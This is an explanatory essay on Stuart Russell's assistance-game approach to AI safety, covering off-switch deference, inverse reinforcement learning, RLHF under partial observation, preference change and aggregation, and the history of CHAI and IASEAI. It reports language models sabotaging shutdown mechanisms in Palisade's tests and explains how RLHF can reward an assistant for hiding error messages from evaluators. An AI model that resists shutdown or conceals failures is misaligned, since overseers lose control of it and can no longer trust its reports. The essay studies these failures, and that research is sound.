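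Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. If the assistant knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, precautions that seem sensible can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, giving the person more precise information about her own system had this effect, although the expected payoff rose from 1 to 4/3. They also constructed games in which letting the assistant send one more message changed it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

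In these games, the person is by definition better off on average when the assistant bypasses her. Garber and colleagues say there is still reason to object, because the payoff may not capture everything she wants. Someone who sees a machine override its switch also has no easy way to tell whether it is using private information on her behalf or has gone wrong. The examples are small, last for one round and assume free feedback. The paper leaves open how often similar situations arise in practice, but very capable machines would surely have a lot of private information.

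### Deference without uncertainty

Some recent work tries to obtain deference in other ways. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. The utilities are strictly ranked, and a lower one affects the machine's choice only when its options tie on all the higher ones. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this approach does not require the machine to be uncertain about people's preferences. Its own approach does not require that uncertainty either. It studies when people with limited time should supervise a machine, which matters because waiting for them usually has drawbacks.

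These methods avoid the problem of fully updated deference, because a machine that values a working switch for its own sake keeps valuing it after learning what people want. Carey's objection still applies, since a programmer could get the ranking wrong as easily as a prior. A short list of safety values should at least be easier to check than a model of everything people care about.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions how much deference people should ask of machines. Earlier definitions generally required a machine to shut down whenever somebody pressed the button, and some also required it not to try to get the button pressed. The paper instead proposes that, in specified circumstances, a machine should not try to prevent shutdown requests. It also allows a machine to encourage a shutdown if its own actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. This deals with the case of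 the toddler in the car, but someone still has to specify the circumstances correctly.

### Language models and shutdown instructions

Tests on real models have given mixed results. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in Palisade Research's experiments, but clearer instructions removed the resistance. In the title of its 2026 journal article, Palisade attributes shutdown resistance in some frontier models to incomplete tasks. Researchers are also developing broader tests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any trajectory, or record of an agent's actions, into a shutdown evaluation.

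None of this confirms or refutes the theorem, because the models differ from the robot in the off-switch game. That robot assigns a probability to every possible value of *U* and compares the expected value of its options. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. Developers also can't assume that a trained model's only goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, so a model that accepts every shutdown may simply have learned to obey.

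The results are still evidence that ordinary training does not already produce Russell's kind of deference. A machine playing the game would treat an explicit instruction to allow shutdown as strong evidence of what the user wanted, and would override it only if confident that the user was mistaken. Some of the models overrode that instruction in order to finish a simple task. A fairer test of the theorem would use a system such as REVOIR, which keeps its uncertainty outside the network, and give it an off switch it could disable.

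## Whether human preferences can be learned from human behaviour

Assistance games and the off-switch theorem both rely on a machine being able to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Russell's third principle makes human behaviour the ultimate source of that knowledge. But behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, even for a machine that can observe all of it, and Russell's own early work showed part of the reason.

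### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took an agent whose behaviour was already optimal and worked out every reward function that would make it so. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out the condition they found. Suppose the agent always takes the same action. P₁ is the table of probabilities that this action leads from each state to each other state, and Pₐ is the table for some alternative action *a*. R lists the reward in each state, γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix. The behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every alternative and in every state,

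(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state if the agent keeps acting as usual, so the condition means that taking a different action for one step never helps.

For example, a woman can spend each evening at home or at the pub, and she always goes to the pub. The condition then reduces to R(pub) ≥ R(home). Rewards of 1 for the pub and 0 for home fit, and so do 100 and 99, or zero for both. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because someone who is indifferent to everything has no reason to behave differently.

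Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the candidate rewards. The first was to prefer rewards that make the observed action better than the next best by as much as possible, within a limit on their size. The second was to prefer small rewards that are zero in most states. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the first rule assigns 1 to the pub and −1 to home. This implies that the woman prefers the pub as strongly as the limit allows, though she may go only because her flat is slightly cold.

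Later methods make other assumptions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used noisy records of real driving. It treats people as noisily rational, so the probability that a driver takes a route falls exponentially as the route gets worse. Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with observed behaviour to give every possible reward function a probability. Their method is closest to Russell's machine, which never settles on one reward function.

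More varied evidence also helps. If the woman still goes to the pub when it means walking a mile in the rain, an observer learns something about how much she likes it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that if an agent randomises its choices in a particular way, observing it in sufficiently different environments is enough to recover its reward function up to a constant. These methods still assume that people act optimally apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes.

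### The chess player who loses

Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a move that leads to a forced loss. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, it has to work out both what she wants and how well she plays from her moves alone.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a person's preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. They described a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which is everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including her biases. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial, since one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. More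 data would not help, because the theorem holds even if the machine knows what the person would do in every situation.

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this preference does little to settle what the chess player wants, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes her. If she made 39 sound moves and one blunder, it seems much simpler to suppose that she wanted to win and slipped once than that she wanted to lose and slipped 39 times. But a program for a player who wants to win and is fairly good at choosing moves can be turned into the other kind by adding two minus signs, one in front of what she wants and one in front of how she pursues it. The new program is only a few characters longer. It describes a player who wants to lose but reliably works against her own aims, so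 she makes exactly the same moves.

Some absurd explanations may be even simpler:

| What the player wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Well, with an occasional blunder |
| To lose | By a method that usually defeats her own aims |
| Nothing | She would make these moves whatever she wanted |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly these moves | As badly as possible |

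The result about the reversed player holds in any programming language that can express such a reversal briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argued, but did not prove, that the last three explanations are simpler than the sensible one. A full account of human error would need a great deal of detail. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument is persuasive, but the reversed player is enough to show that we cannot identify what someone wants by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour.

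Asking the player does not solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. The reversed player would say she had wanted to win.

People nevertheless judge one another's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Designers would have to build some of these into a machine. Even the modest assumption that people usually get closer to what they want than to its opposite rules out the reversed player. It helps less with a smoker who says she wants to give up and then buys another packet. She may prefer smoking and be saying what her doctor likes to hear, or she may prefer to stop but be unable to. Two observers could both correctly predict when she will smoke and still disagree about which she prefers.

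The theorem therefore shows that Russell's third principle is incomplete, because the robot in an assistance game already needs a model of how people act, and at least part of that model has to come from a source other than their behaviour.

### Modelling how people think

Russell answers that machines must take account of how human minds work. People pursue distant goals through nearer ones. Someone writing an essay, for example, decides to write the introduction, then a sentence, then a word. A machine watching her type has to work out which of many overlapping tasks she is in the middle of, or it will misread what she is trying to do.

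Researchers have begun to model people's biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a 2020 study in which a neural network was better than competing methods at predicting whether chess players were about to make a mistake. Chess is an unusually easy case because the observer already knows that the players want to win and a strong program can identify their blunders, whereas an observer of someone choosing a career has neither advantage.

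Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that a list of known biases would be enough, because researchers may have missed important ones. They favour *resource rationality*, which treats many biases as sensible ways of using limited time and attention. A shopper who buys the first acceptable kettle, for example, may be sensibly avoiding an afternoon of searching for the best one. This approach reduces the range of mistakes a machine has to consider, but somebody still has to decide what the person's limits are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the true relationship between preferences and behaviour very complex.

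So far, researchers can model a few biases in tasks where the goal is largely known, but they are far from a general account of human error. Language models may offer a shortcut. They have been trained on an enormous amount of writing in which people judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and have probably learned many of the assumptions that people share. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would still apply, because designers would be assuming that those judgements were right, but this is a much better assumption than perfect rationality.

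### Feedback from people who cannot see everything

Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour also requires knowing what they believed when they acted. This already matters for RLHF, in which models learn from people's ratings, because someone rating an AI agent's work may see only a summary or a log of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) studies what training produces in that case.

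In their example, an assistant is installing software and can hide error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. The evaluator then can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all installations succeed, and that a success is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0. If the log doesn't mention the software, the evaluator thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely, and so values the log at −3.

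| What the assistant does | True average value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Does not try | 0 | −3 |

The training unintentionally rewards hiding errors. With these numbers, leaving errors visible would earn more reward only if the evaluator were more than 83 per cent sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

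The main theorem of Lang and colleagues covers cases in which what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. It compares the policy that RLHF selects with the one that is really best. If the selected policy is not really best, and RLHF would not have selected the best one, the selected policy must have at least one of two faults:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the evaluator overestimates it more than the best policy, and it looks better.
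- *Overjustification*: the evaluator underestimates it less than the best policy, but it is worse.

The proof uses the fact that the difference between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The selected policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger than the best policy's, or its average underestimate must be smaller.

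Overjustification can waste a lot of effort. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends his whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

The theorem does not show that RLHF always goes wrong. If evaluators see everything and choose with only random error, their choices are enough to identify the best policy. The problem would also disappear if evaluators knew exactly how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, an assumption Lang and colleagues call unrealistic.

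A developer could try to correct for what evaluators cannot see. Lang and colleagues proved that this sometimes works, but that in other cases several reward functions fit the feedback equally well, even if the developer knows precisely what the evaluators believe. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the developer cannot tell from the feedback which the evaluator would prefer. The corrected version of RLHF found the best policy in three of four small simulations, once by luck, while ordinary RLHF found it in none.

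Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, took the idea further. They discuss an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows they thought the hand had grasped it can correctly treat their approval as evidence that they like grasping. Lang and Forré represent a belief as a list of features the evaluator thinks are present, and how strongly. The ambiguity about the evaluator's preferences disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the available observations are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They suggest using AI models to approximate those beliefs, but the work is theoretical. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026)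 objects that methods of this kind need known right answers or beliefs that someone can measure, which limits their use in open-ended tasks.

It would be natural to blame RLHF for all this and expect a true assistance game to avoid it. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, again including Russell, found that even an assistant that shares the person's goals may have reasons to withhold information:

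- It may know something she does not, and be able to signal this only by what it lets her see.
- If she simply takes the best immediate option, it may hide something to find out what she prefers. This reason disappears if she can tell it her preferences, or if she plays the game optimally.
- If she makes more mistakes when she has all the facts, it may give her an easier choice, much as an adviser might show a client three pension funds instead of forty.

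Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because someone who knows the assistant's strategy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs about the world. However, few users will know the strategy of the systems they use.

People can also misjudge an assistant after seeing everything it did, because if they rate its advice as soon as they receive it, they have to guess how it will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) separates this problem from the one Lang and colleagues studied.

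### Preferences that change

Some preferences don't exist yet when a machine tries to learn them. In the interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell told the physicist Sean Carroll that he didn't know whether he would like durian because he had never tried it. Some people love the fruit and others can't bear its smell. A school leaver choosing between coal mining and librarianship is in the same position, with more at stake. Even experience may not settle the matter. Russell cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. A long dental treatment that finishes gently may therefore leave a better memory than a short one, even if it hurts more in total. A machine would have to decide whether to prioritise how the patient feels during the treatment or how they remember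 it.

Preferences also change over a lifetime. Russell asks whether a machine in 2022 should act on the preferences a person has in 2022, the preferences they will have in 2035 or some average of the two. The question doesn't arise in the basic assistance game, which fixes the person's preferences at the start.

What a machine has reason to do depends on whether it judges its success by what a person wanted at the beginning or by what she wants at the end. Suppose Harriet wants to play the violin well, and the machine can get her to a satisfaction of 4 out of 10. If it could persuade her to prefer television, it could get her to 9. Judged by what she wants at the end, the machine has reason to persuade her. Using her original preferences removes that reason, but the machine might still be arranging violin lessons twenty years after she lost interest.

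Russell admits that he doesn't know how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists this among the open problems. He believes recommender algorithms already do something similar, although the evidence for that is weak.

Forbidding machines to influence preferences at all would not work either. Russell thinks people acquire many of their preferences by adopting those that would explain the behaviour of the people around them, and for many people chatbots now play a part in this too. Good teachers also change what their pupils want, and we don't usually call that manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine manipulates someone when it steers her into situations where she acts badly by her own standards. To apply this test, the machine must already know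 what she wants and how she errs, and it cannot learn this from her behaviour alone.

### Adding up preferences

A powerful machine would affect billions of people. In Noema, the editor Nathan Gardels argued that people don't universally agree on what makes a good life, so nobody can align AI with "human values". Russell replied that he wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, with a separate model for everyone on Earth. He pointed out that Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles.

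He also argued that a machine that maximised the sum of everybody's utilities would respect plural values automatically. An action that affected only Chinese people or only Americans would reflect that group's preferences. An action that affected both groups would require somebody to make trade-offs, whether an AI system, the United Nations or God.

This is a good reply to the charge that Russell wants to impose one morality on everyone. It is less successful against Gardels's claim that cultural outlooks are incommensurate, meaning that they have no common measure, because adding up different people's preferences requires such a measure. Suppose a town can build a playground or a car park. Ann prefers the playground and Bob the car park. If each assigns a utility of 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other, the result is a tie. Multiplying all Bob's utilities by ten changes none of his choices,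 but the car park now wins by 10 to 1. The scale would not matter if the machine served only Bob, but here it decides the outcome, and Ann's and Bob's separate choices cannot show which scale is right.

Russell's lecture slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), mention several versions of this difficulty. One is the philosopher Robert Nozick's *utility monster*, who gets so much more pleasure from everything than other people do that maximising total pleasure would mean giving him all of it. Another is what Russell calls the Somalia problem, in which a household robot that counts everyone equally leaves its owner without dinner because people in Somalia need it more.

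The slides also cite a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If people have the same beliefs about the future, any policy that cannot be improved for one person without harming another maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights. Russell and two colleagues extended it to people with different beliefs, and found that the weights should shift towards those whose predictions come true. For example, if Ann puts the chance of rain at 80 per cent and Bob puts it at 20 per cent, and they start with equal weights, Ann's preferences count four times as much as Bob's after it rains. Both could accept this in advance, because each expects to be right. Over a lifetime, though, people with poor information would lose much of their influence.

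Russell also lists the preferences of evil people, and preferences about one's standing relative to others, among the unsolved problems. If everyone on a street wants the biggest house, a machine can satisfy only one of them, however much it builds. It could give less weight to envy and none to sadism, but it would not learn to do so from people's behaviour. In Noema, Russell said that the right to life should always override a religious belief that requires killing someone. Most people would agree, but simply adding up everyone's preferences does not guarantee that result, because enough fervent believers could outweigh one victim. Somebody has to add the limit as a moral judgement, even though Russell warns against putting values into machines.

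Future people raise a further difficulty, because they have no behaviour to observe and the machine's decisions may determine whether they exist. Adding up utility would rank 200 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each, above 10 billion people at 10 each, because the total is twice as large. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the preference for the larger population the repugnant conclusion. Using average utility would avoid that conclusion, but would count against creating a happy person who was slightly less happy than everyone else.

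### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Tan and colleagues think these difficulties come from a mistake about what AI should aim for. They object to four common assumptions: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents should do so, that AI should satisfy its user's preferences, and that AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a machine misses if it learns only the preferences.

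They also argue that some values cannot be measured on a common scale, even for one person. Suppose someone cannot decide between a job abroad and staying near an elderly parent. If the two options had exactly equal utility, an extra £500 a year would make the person choose the job. Often the person still cannot decide, which suggests that they have no complete ranking for a machine to discover.

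Tan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. An AI tax adviser, for example, would follow the standards of a good tax adviser and would not help a client evade tax, however much the client wanted to. A general assistant would likewise follow the ideal of a good assistant. Society would then have many systems with different standards, rather than a single machine trying to maximise the satisfaction of humanity.

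Russell's broad definition of preferences answers part of this, because it already includes fairness, loyalty and the reasons behind a choice. A missing exchange rate is also less of a problem for a machine that is uncertain and can ask the person, because it can leave the decision about the job to them. Tan and colleagues themselves mention ways to represent incomplete preferences mathematically. Negotiated standards bring back a difficulty Russell's proposal was meant to avoid, since a written standard can leave something out just as a written objective can. People would also have to make trade-offs to agree on one.

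The objection weakens Russell's sum more than his idea of learning from people. Role-based standards seem the better guide for a tax adviser, because people have long experience of what good advisers do. They would be less help to a superintelligence, which would have options no human professional has had and would need some way to work out what people would want.

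## The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in August 2016. It brought together researchers from computer science, psychology and game theory, because all three fields study how to work out what people want from what they do. Open Philanthropy, the centre's main funder, listed seven colleagues who joined him. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who both work on robots, and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at the University of Michigan.

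*Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) gives the centre's objective as developing the "conceptual and technical wherewithal" to turn AI research towards provably beneficial systems. A system is provably beneficial if it can be proved, under stated assumptions, that people are better off with it. The early list of topics included learning values from text and video, handling words such as "health" and "death" that nobody has fully defined, and the effects of human inconsistency.

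The founders presented control mainly as a problem for the future, but by its sixth year the centre was emphasising the present. CHAI (2022) argued that people were "already in over our heads" because social media and search algorithms chose what half the world's population saw each day.

### Why a funder wanted an academic centre

In 2016 few academics worked on AI safety. Open Philanthropy thought a centre would make it easier for researchers to discuss the subject, learn about it and perhaps build a career on it, and would let those already interested spend more time on it. It also thought a well-funded group at a major university might establish safety as an ordinary part of machine learning. Its own research suggested that new academic centres had often helped to create new fields.

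Much of Open Philanthropy's case for funding the centre rested on Russell. It knew of no other mainstream academic of similar seniority who was so focused on the risks of advanced AI. It was less sure that the centre would succeed, and estimated a 50 per cent chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers.

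Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, quotes Russell as wanting to find excellent doctoral students and postdocs and to start training "the researchers who will take this forward".

### The money

Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, has recommended three grants for the centre's general work:

| Year | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.11 million |
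| 2019 | $200,000 | 2 years | $0.10 million |
| 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | $2.39 million |

The small grant was for research by graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. The largest grant renewed the first and was meant to expand research and student training. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* notes that the funder updated the amount in April 2024. That grant would run out in about 2026 on its original timetable.

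The three grants total about $17.7 million, a large sum for a university group but less than Russell thought he could use. In 2016 he estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Even the 2021 grant provides only about a third of that $7 million per year.

Russell had little other funding at the start. The Future of Life Institute had given about $340,000, the US military's research agency DARPA $280,000 and the Leverhulme Trust $1.5 million spread over ten years. He had already committed most of it, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding. He had also applied for $7 million to $10 million from the US National Science Foundation, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result. CHAI therefore owes its existence largely to one donor,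 Open Philanthropy. Russell reported in 2023 that independent donors support the centre, and that its first government-funded event was a National Science Foundation workshop in October 2022. The 51 attendees worked on a research agenda for AI systems that engineers could verify.

### Students, fellows and workshops

CHAI belongs to the Berkeley AI Research Lab and mostly does the ordinary work of a university group. Faculty members supervise doctoral students and postdocs, who write papers together. The centre also takes interns, including policy interns.

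Rohin Shah, who defended assistance games in the argument with Richard Ngo, is an example of what the funder had hoped for. According to CHAI's *Our People*, he began his doctorate on program synthesis, in which computers write programs, and joined the centre in his fourth year after becoming convinced that safety mattered. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* records that his Alignment Newsletter grew out of a series of e-mails circulated inside CHAI.

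In the year to April 2023, student researchers at the centre published 32 papers and four students completed their doctorates. CHAI added three postdocs, two graduate students and four affiliated faculty members. The menu on CHAI's *News* page lists no later annual report, so there are no comparable totals for the years since language models came to dominate the field.

The annual workshop, first held in May 2017, has continued to grow. More than 200 people attended the seventh, in June 2023, at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, for tutorials and discussions on eight subjects from value learning to human cognition. For the tenth, in June 2026, the organisers planned to invite about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). They applied the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat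 what they heard but not reveal who said it. Students could win a place by submitting a poster.

The centre's programme for June 2025 shows how its interests have widened. Cassidy Laidlaw presented AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, in a session on cooperation. The next day CHAI held a session on "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models that researchers train to behave badly so they can study the fault.

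### Research beyond assistance games

CHAI's best-known result outside assistance games concerns *adversarial robustness*, or how well a system performs against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. They trained a second program to find positions that KataGo played badly. The second program was a poor Go player, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It won mainly by letting KataGo surround a group of stones and then slowly encircling the surrounding stones. KataGo did not defend against this until it was too late. People could also learn the tactic and use it to beat KataGo.

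The experiment shows that a system can beat every human champion and still fail in a situation a club player would handle easily. Russell concludes in his report that such programs do not really understand Go. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, since a player can understand a game and still have a blind spot. KataGo remained vulnerable even after its developers trained it against the attack, which makes it harder to trust Pinker's and LeCun's view that engineers will test a machine and fix what goes wrong.

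Another group studies recommender algorithms. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the ones they would have seen in chronological order. In the final version of the study, published in 2025, the algorithm showed people more angry posts and more hostility towards their political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked. The study supports Russell's complaint about engagement as an objective, since it shows that clicks are a poor guide to what people say they want. It does not prove his claim about altered preferences.

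Carroll also worked on the theory of changing preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper that CHAI lists among its news, Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a machine should do when its own actions can alter a person's preferences. Some definitions gave the machine a reason to influence people in ways they might not want, like the machine that talks Harriet out of the violin and into television. The others made it too cautious to be of much use. The researchers concluded that there may be no straightforward solution.

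Scott Emmons and colleagues, again including Russell, studied cooperation among machines that share a goal. They looked at teams whose members all follow the same strategy, such as twenty delivery robots running one program. They proved in 2022 that if engineers improve the program until no small change to it would help the team, then no single robot can help by switching to another program, however different. Two robots that switched together might still help the team, so the theorem guarantees some stability but not the best result.

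More recent research concerns irreversible mistakes. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees try everything, which is acceptable only if the learner can recover from its errors. A machine with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding disaster each day has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand days (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). In 2025 Ben Plaut (a research fellow at the centre), Hanlin Zhu and Russell studied a machine that can ask a mentor what to do. They proved that, in general, the machine must either keep asking at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough for standard methods to learn, the machine can ask less and less often while doing almost as well as the mentor.

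This gives a machine a reason to ask for help even without a theory of human preferences. But it requires a mentor who knows how to avoid the disaster, and such mentors may be scarce for the decisions a superintelligence would face.

### Where the researchers went

CHAI's list of 22 former students and staff gives a rough idea of its influence, though some entries are out of date. Seven were at Google, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta. Five held university posts, among them Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford. Another five had gone to AI safety organisations, including METR and the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs. Adam Gleave founded a research organisation, FAR AI.

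Several of those who joined companies work on safety there. Shah and Alex Turner went to Google DeepMind, and Sam Toyer joined OpenAI's model safety team. Dragan, one of the founding investigators, became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025).

Companies build all the most capable AI models, so a sceptic could reasonably doubt how much a university centre can achieve. CHAI can publish a better design, but it cannot make anyone use it. The companies have hired its graduates while continuing to train language models in ways Russell considers unsafe. Anyone who accepts his case for a prohibition might even worry that the centre is contributing to the AI race by supplying developers with skilled staff and a reassuring safety team.

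The case for the centre is that its researchers take its ideas with them to later jobs. Someone who has spent five years studying the flaws of fixed objectives is more likely to notice them in a company's training methods, and Dragan is in a position to act on them. According to his profile, Shah now looks for ways to specify good behaviour other than reward functions, which is close to Russell's concern, though not to his solution. A university can also publish an embarrassing result about a commercial product without the company's permission, as happened with the Twitter study.

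CHAI has done well by the standards Open Philanthropy set in 2016. It trained researchers who stayed in the field, and its papers appear at the main machine learning conferences. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without CHAI, because interest in AI safety rose everywhere after the release of ChatGPT. The centre has so far failed to meet Russell's more ambitious standard of redirecting AI research as a whole, since none of the leading companies builds its main models as assistance games.

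CHAI has also tried to influence governments. Russell's 2023 report calls his involvement "instrumental" in moving recommender systems into the high-risk category of the European Union's AI Act. The European Parliament's 2023 draft put the largest social media platforms' recommenders in that category, but the final Act left them out. The report also describes a brief to the US Supreme Court in which Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the centre, and others argued that a platform's liability should depend on whether it contributed to harm, not on the type of algorithm it used. Lawyers and justices discussed the brief at the hearing, but the Court decided the case without ruling on how the law that shields platforms applies to recommendations.

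### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

In 2024 Russell helped to set up the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a Paris-based non-profit with a wider membership and a more political purpose than CHAI. He is its founding president, and Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, has served as its interim executive director. The association publishes positions on standards, regulation and international cooperation, supports research and holds an annual conference.

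The first conference took place on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before governments met in the same city for the AI Action Summit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, hosted it at its headquarters. Speakers included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Joseph Stiglitz and Maria Ressa. In his opening remarks, which appear in Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*, Russell compared humanity to passengers about to board an aeroplane that must stay in the air forever, with no safety standards in place. He said the future could contain safe and ethical AI or no AI at all, and that the world was pursuing a third option.

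Some speakers did not share his hopes for a technical remedy. According to SCTY's account, the economist Stiglitz called alignment "essentially impossible". He reasoned that companies whose interests differ from society's will build AI that serves society badly, and that regulation can only partly correct this. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face said nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark favoured *tool AI* over AGI. Tool AI systems are tightly limited and help people with particular tasks.

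The association ended the conference with a ten-point call to action that asked for binding safety standards, global cooperation and more public money for research. At the summit, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration, and Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "strangle" AI. An attendee from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, observed in the group's *IASEAI '25* (2025) that the conference had mainly gathered people already committed to AI safety. The attendee urged them to engage with people who doubted the need for regulation, including those worried about competitiveness or national security.

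A year later the association met at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris from 24 to 26 February. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026). The programme covered both policy and technical research, and scientists from the German research centre DFKI presented work on safe AI and ran a workshop. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* reports that participants stressed the urgent need for international "red lines", or limits that no developer may cross. After the first conference, the Center for AI Policy had warned that the main difficulty would be turning broad principles into enforceable rules.

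## The safety rules Russell wants for AI developers

Russell had proposed enforceable rules well before the association's first conference. In July 2023 he gave a list of them to a US Senate judiciary subcommittee, in testimony that CHAI published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). At a second Senate event that December, he focused on the principle that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that a system is safe before releasing it. Governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation and medicines this way. Food safety experts had told him that far more regulations apply to sandwiches than to AI systems.

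### What a developer would have to do

Under the July proposals, a company would need a licence to sell a language model. It would also have to register the model, the hardware and possibly any very large training run. Russell didn't think this had to be burdensome. Roughly 50,000 new restaurants open in the United States every year, even though each needs about ten permits. Registration matters because regulators can't order a company to withdraw a system they don't know about.

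The developer would then have to show that the system would not cross certain red lines. It must not copy itself, break into other computers, help anyone make biological or chemical weapons, reveal secrets that matter to national security, or defame real people. If the system crossed a red line after release, the developer would have to withdraw it immediately and might have to pay a fine.

Russell admitted that nobody could yet write a rule that would exclude only the systems that threaten human existence, and that a system could stay within every red line and still do harm. But he expected the rules to help indirectly, because a developer who has to show that a model will never copy itself must learn to predict and control it, and that research would help with larger dangers too.

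Some of the red lines are much more practical than others. An engineer can define self-replication fairly precisely and watch for it, but defamation depends on whether a sentence is true and on the law where someone reads it. Nobody can prove that a chatbot answering questions about millions of people will never defame one of them, so a strict rule against defamation would remove every current chatbot from the market. Russell accepts such consequences, and wrote "so be it" about cases where a provider can't show that its system meets the criteria.

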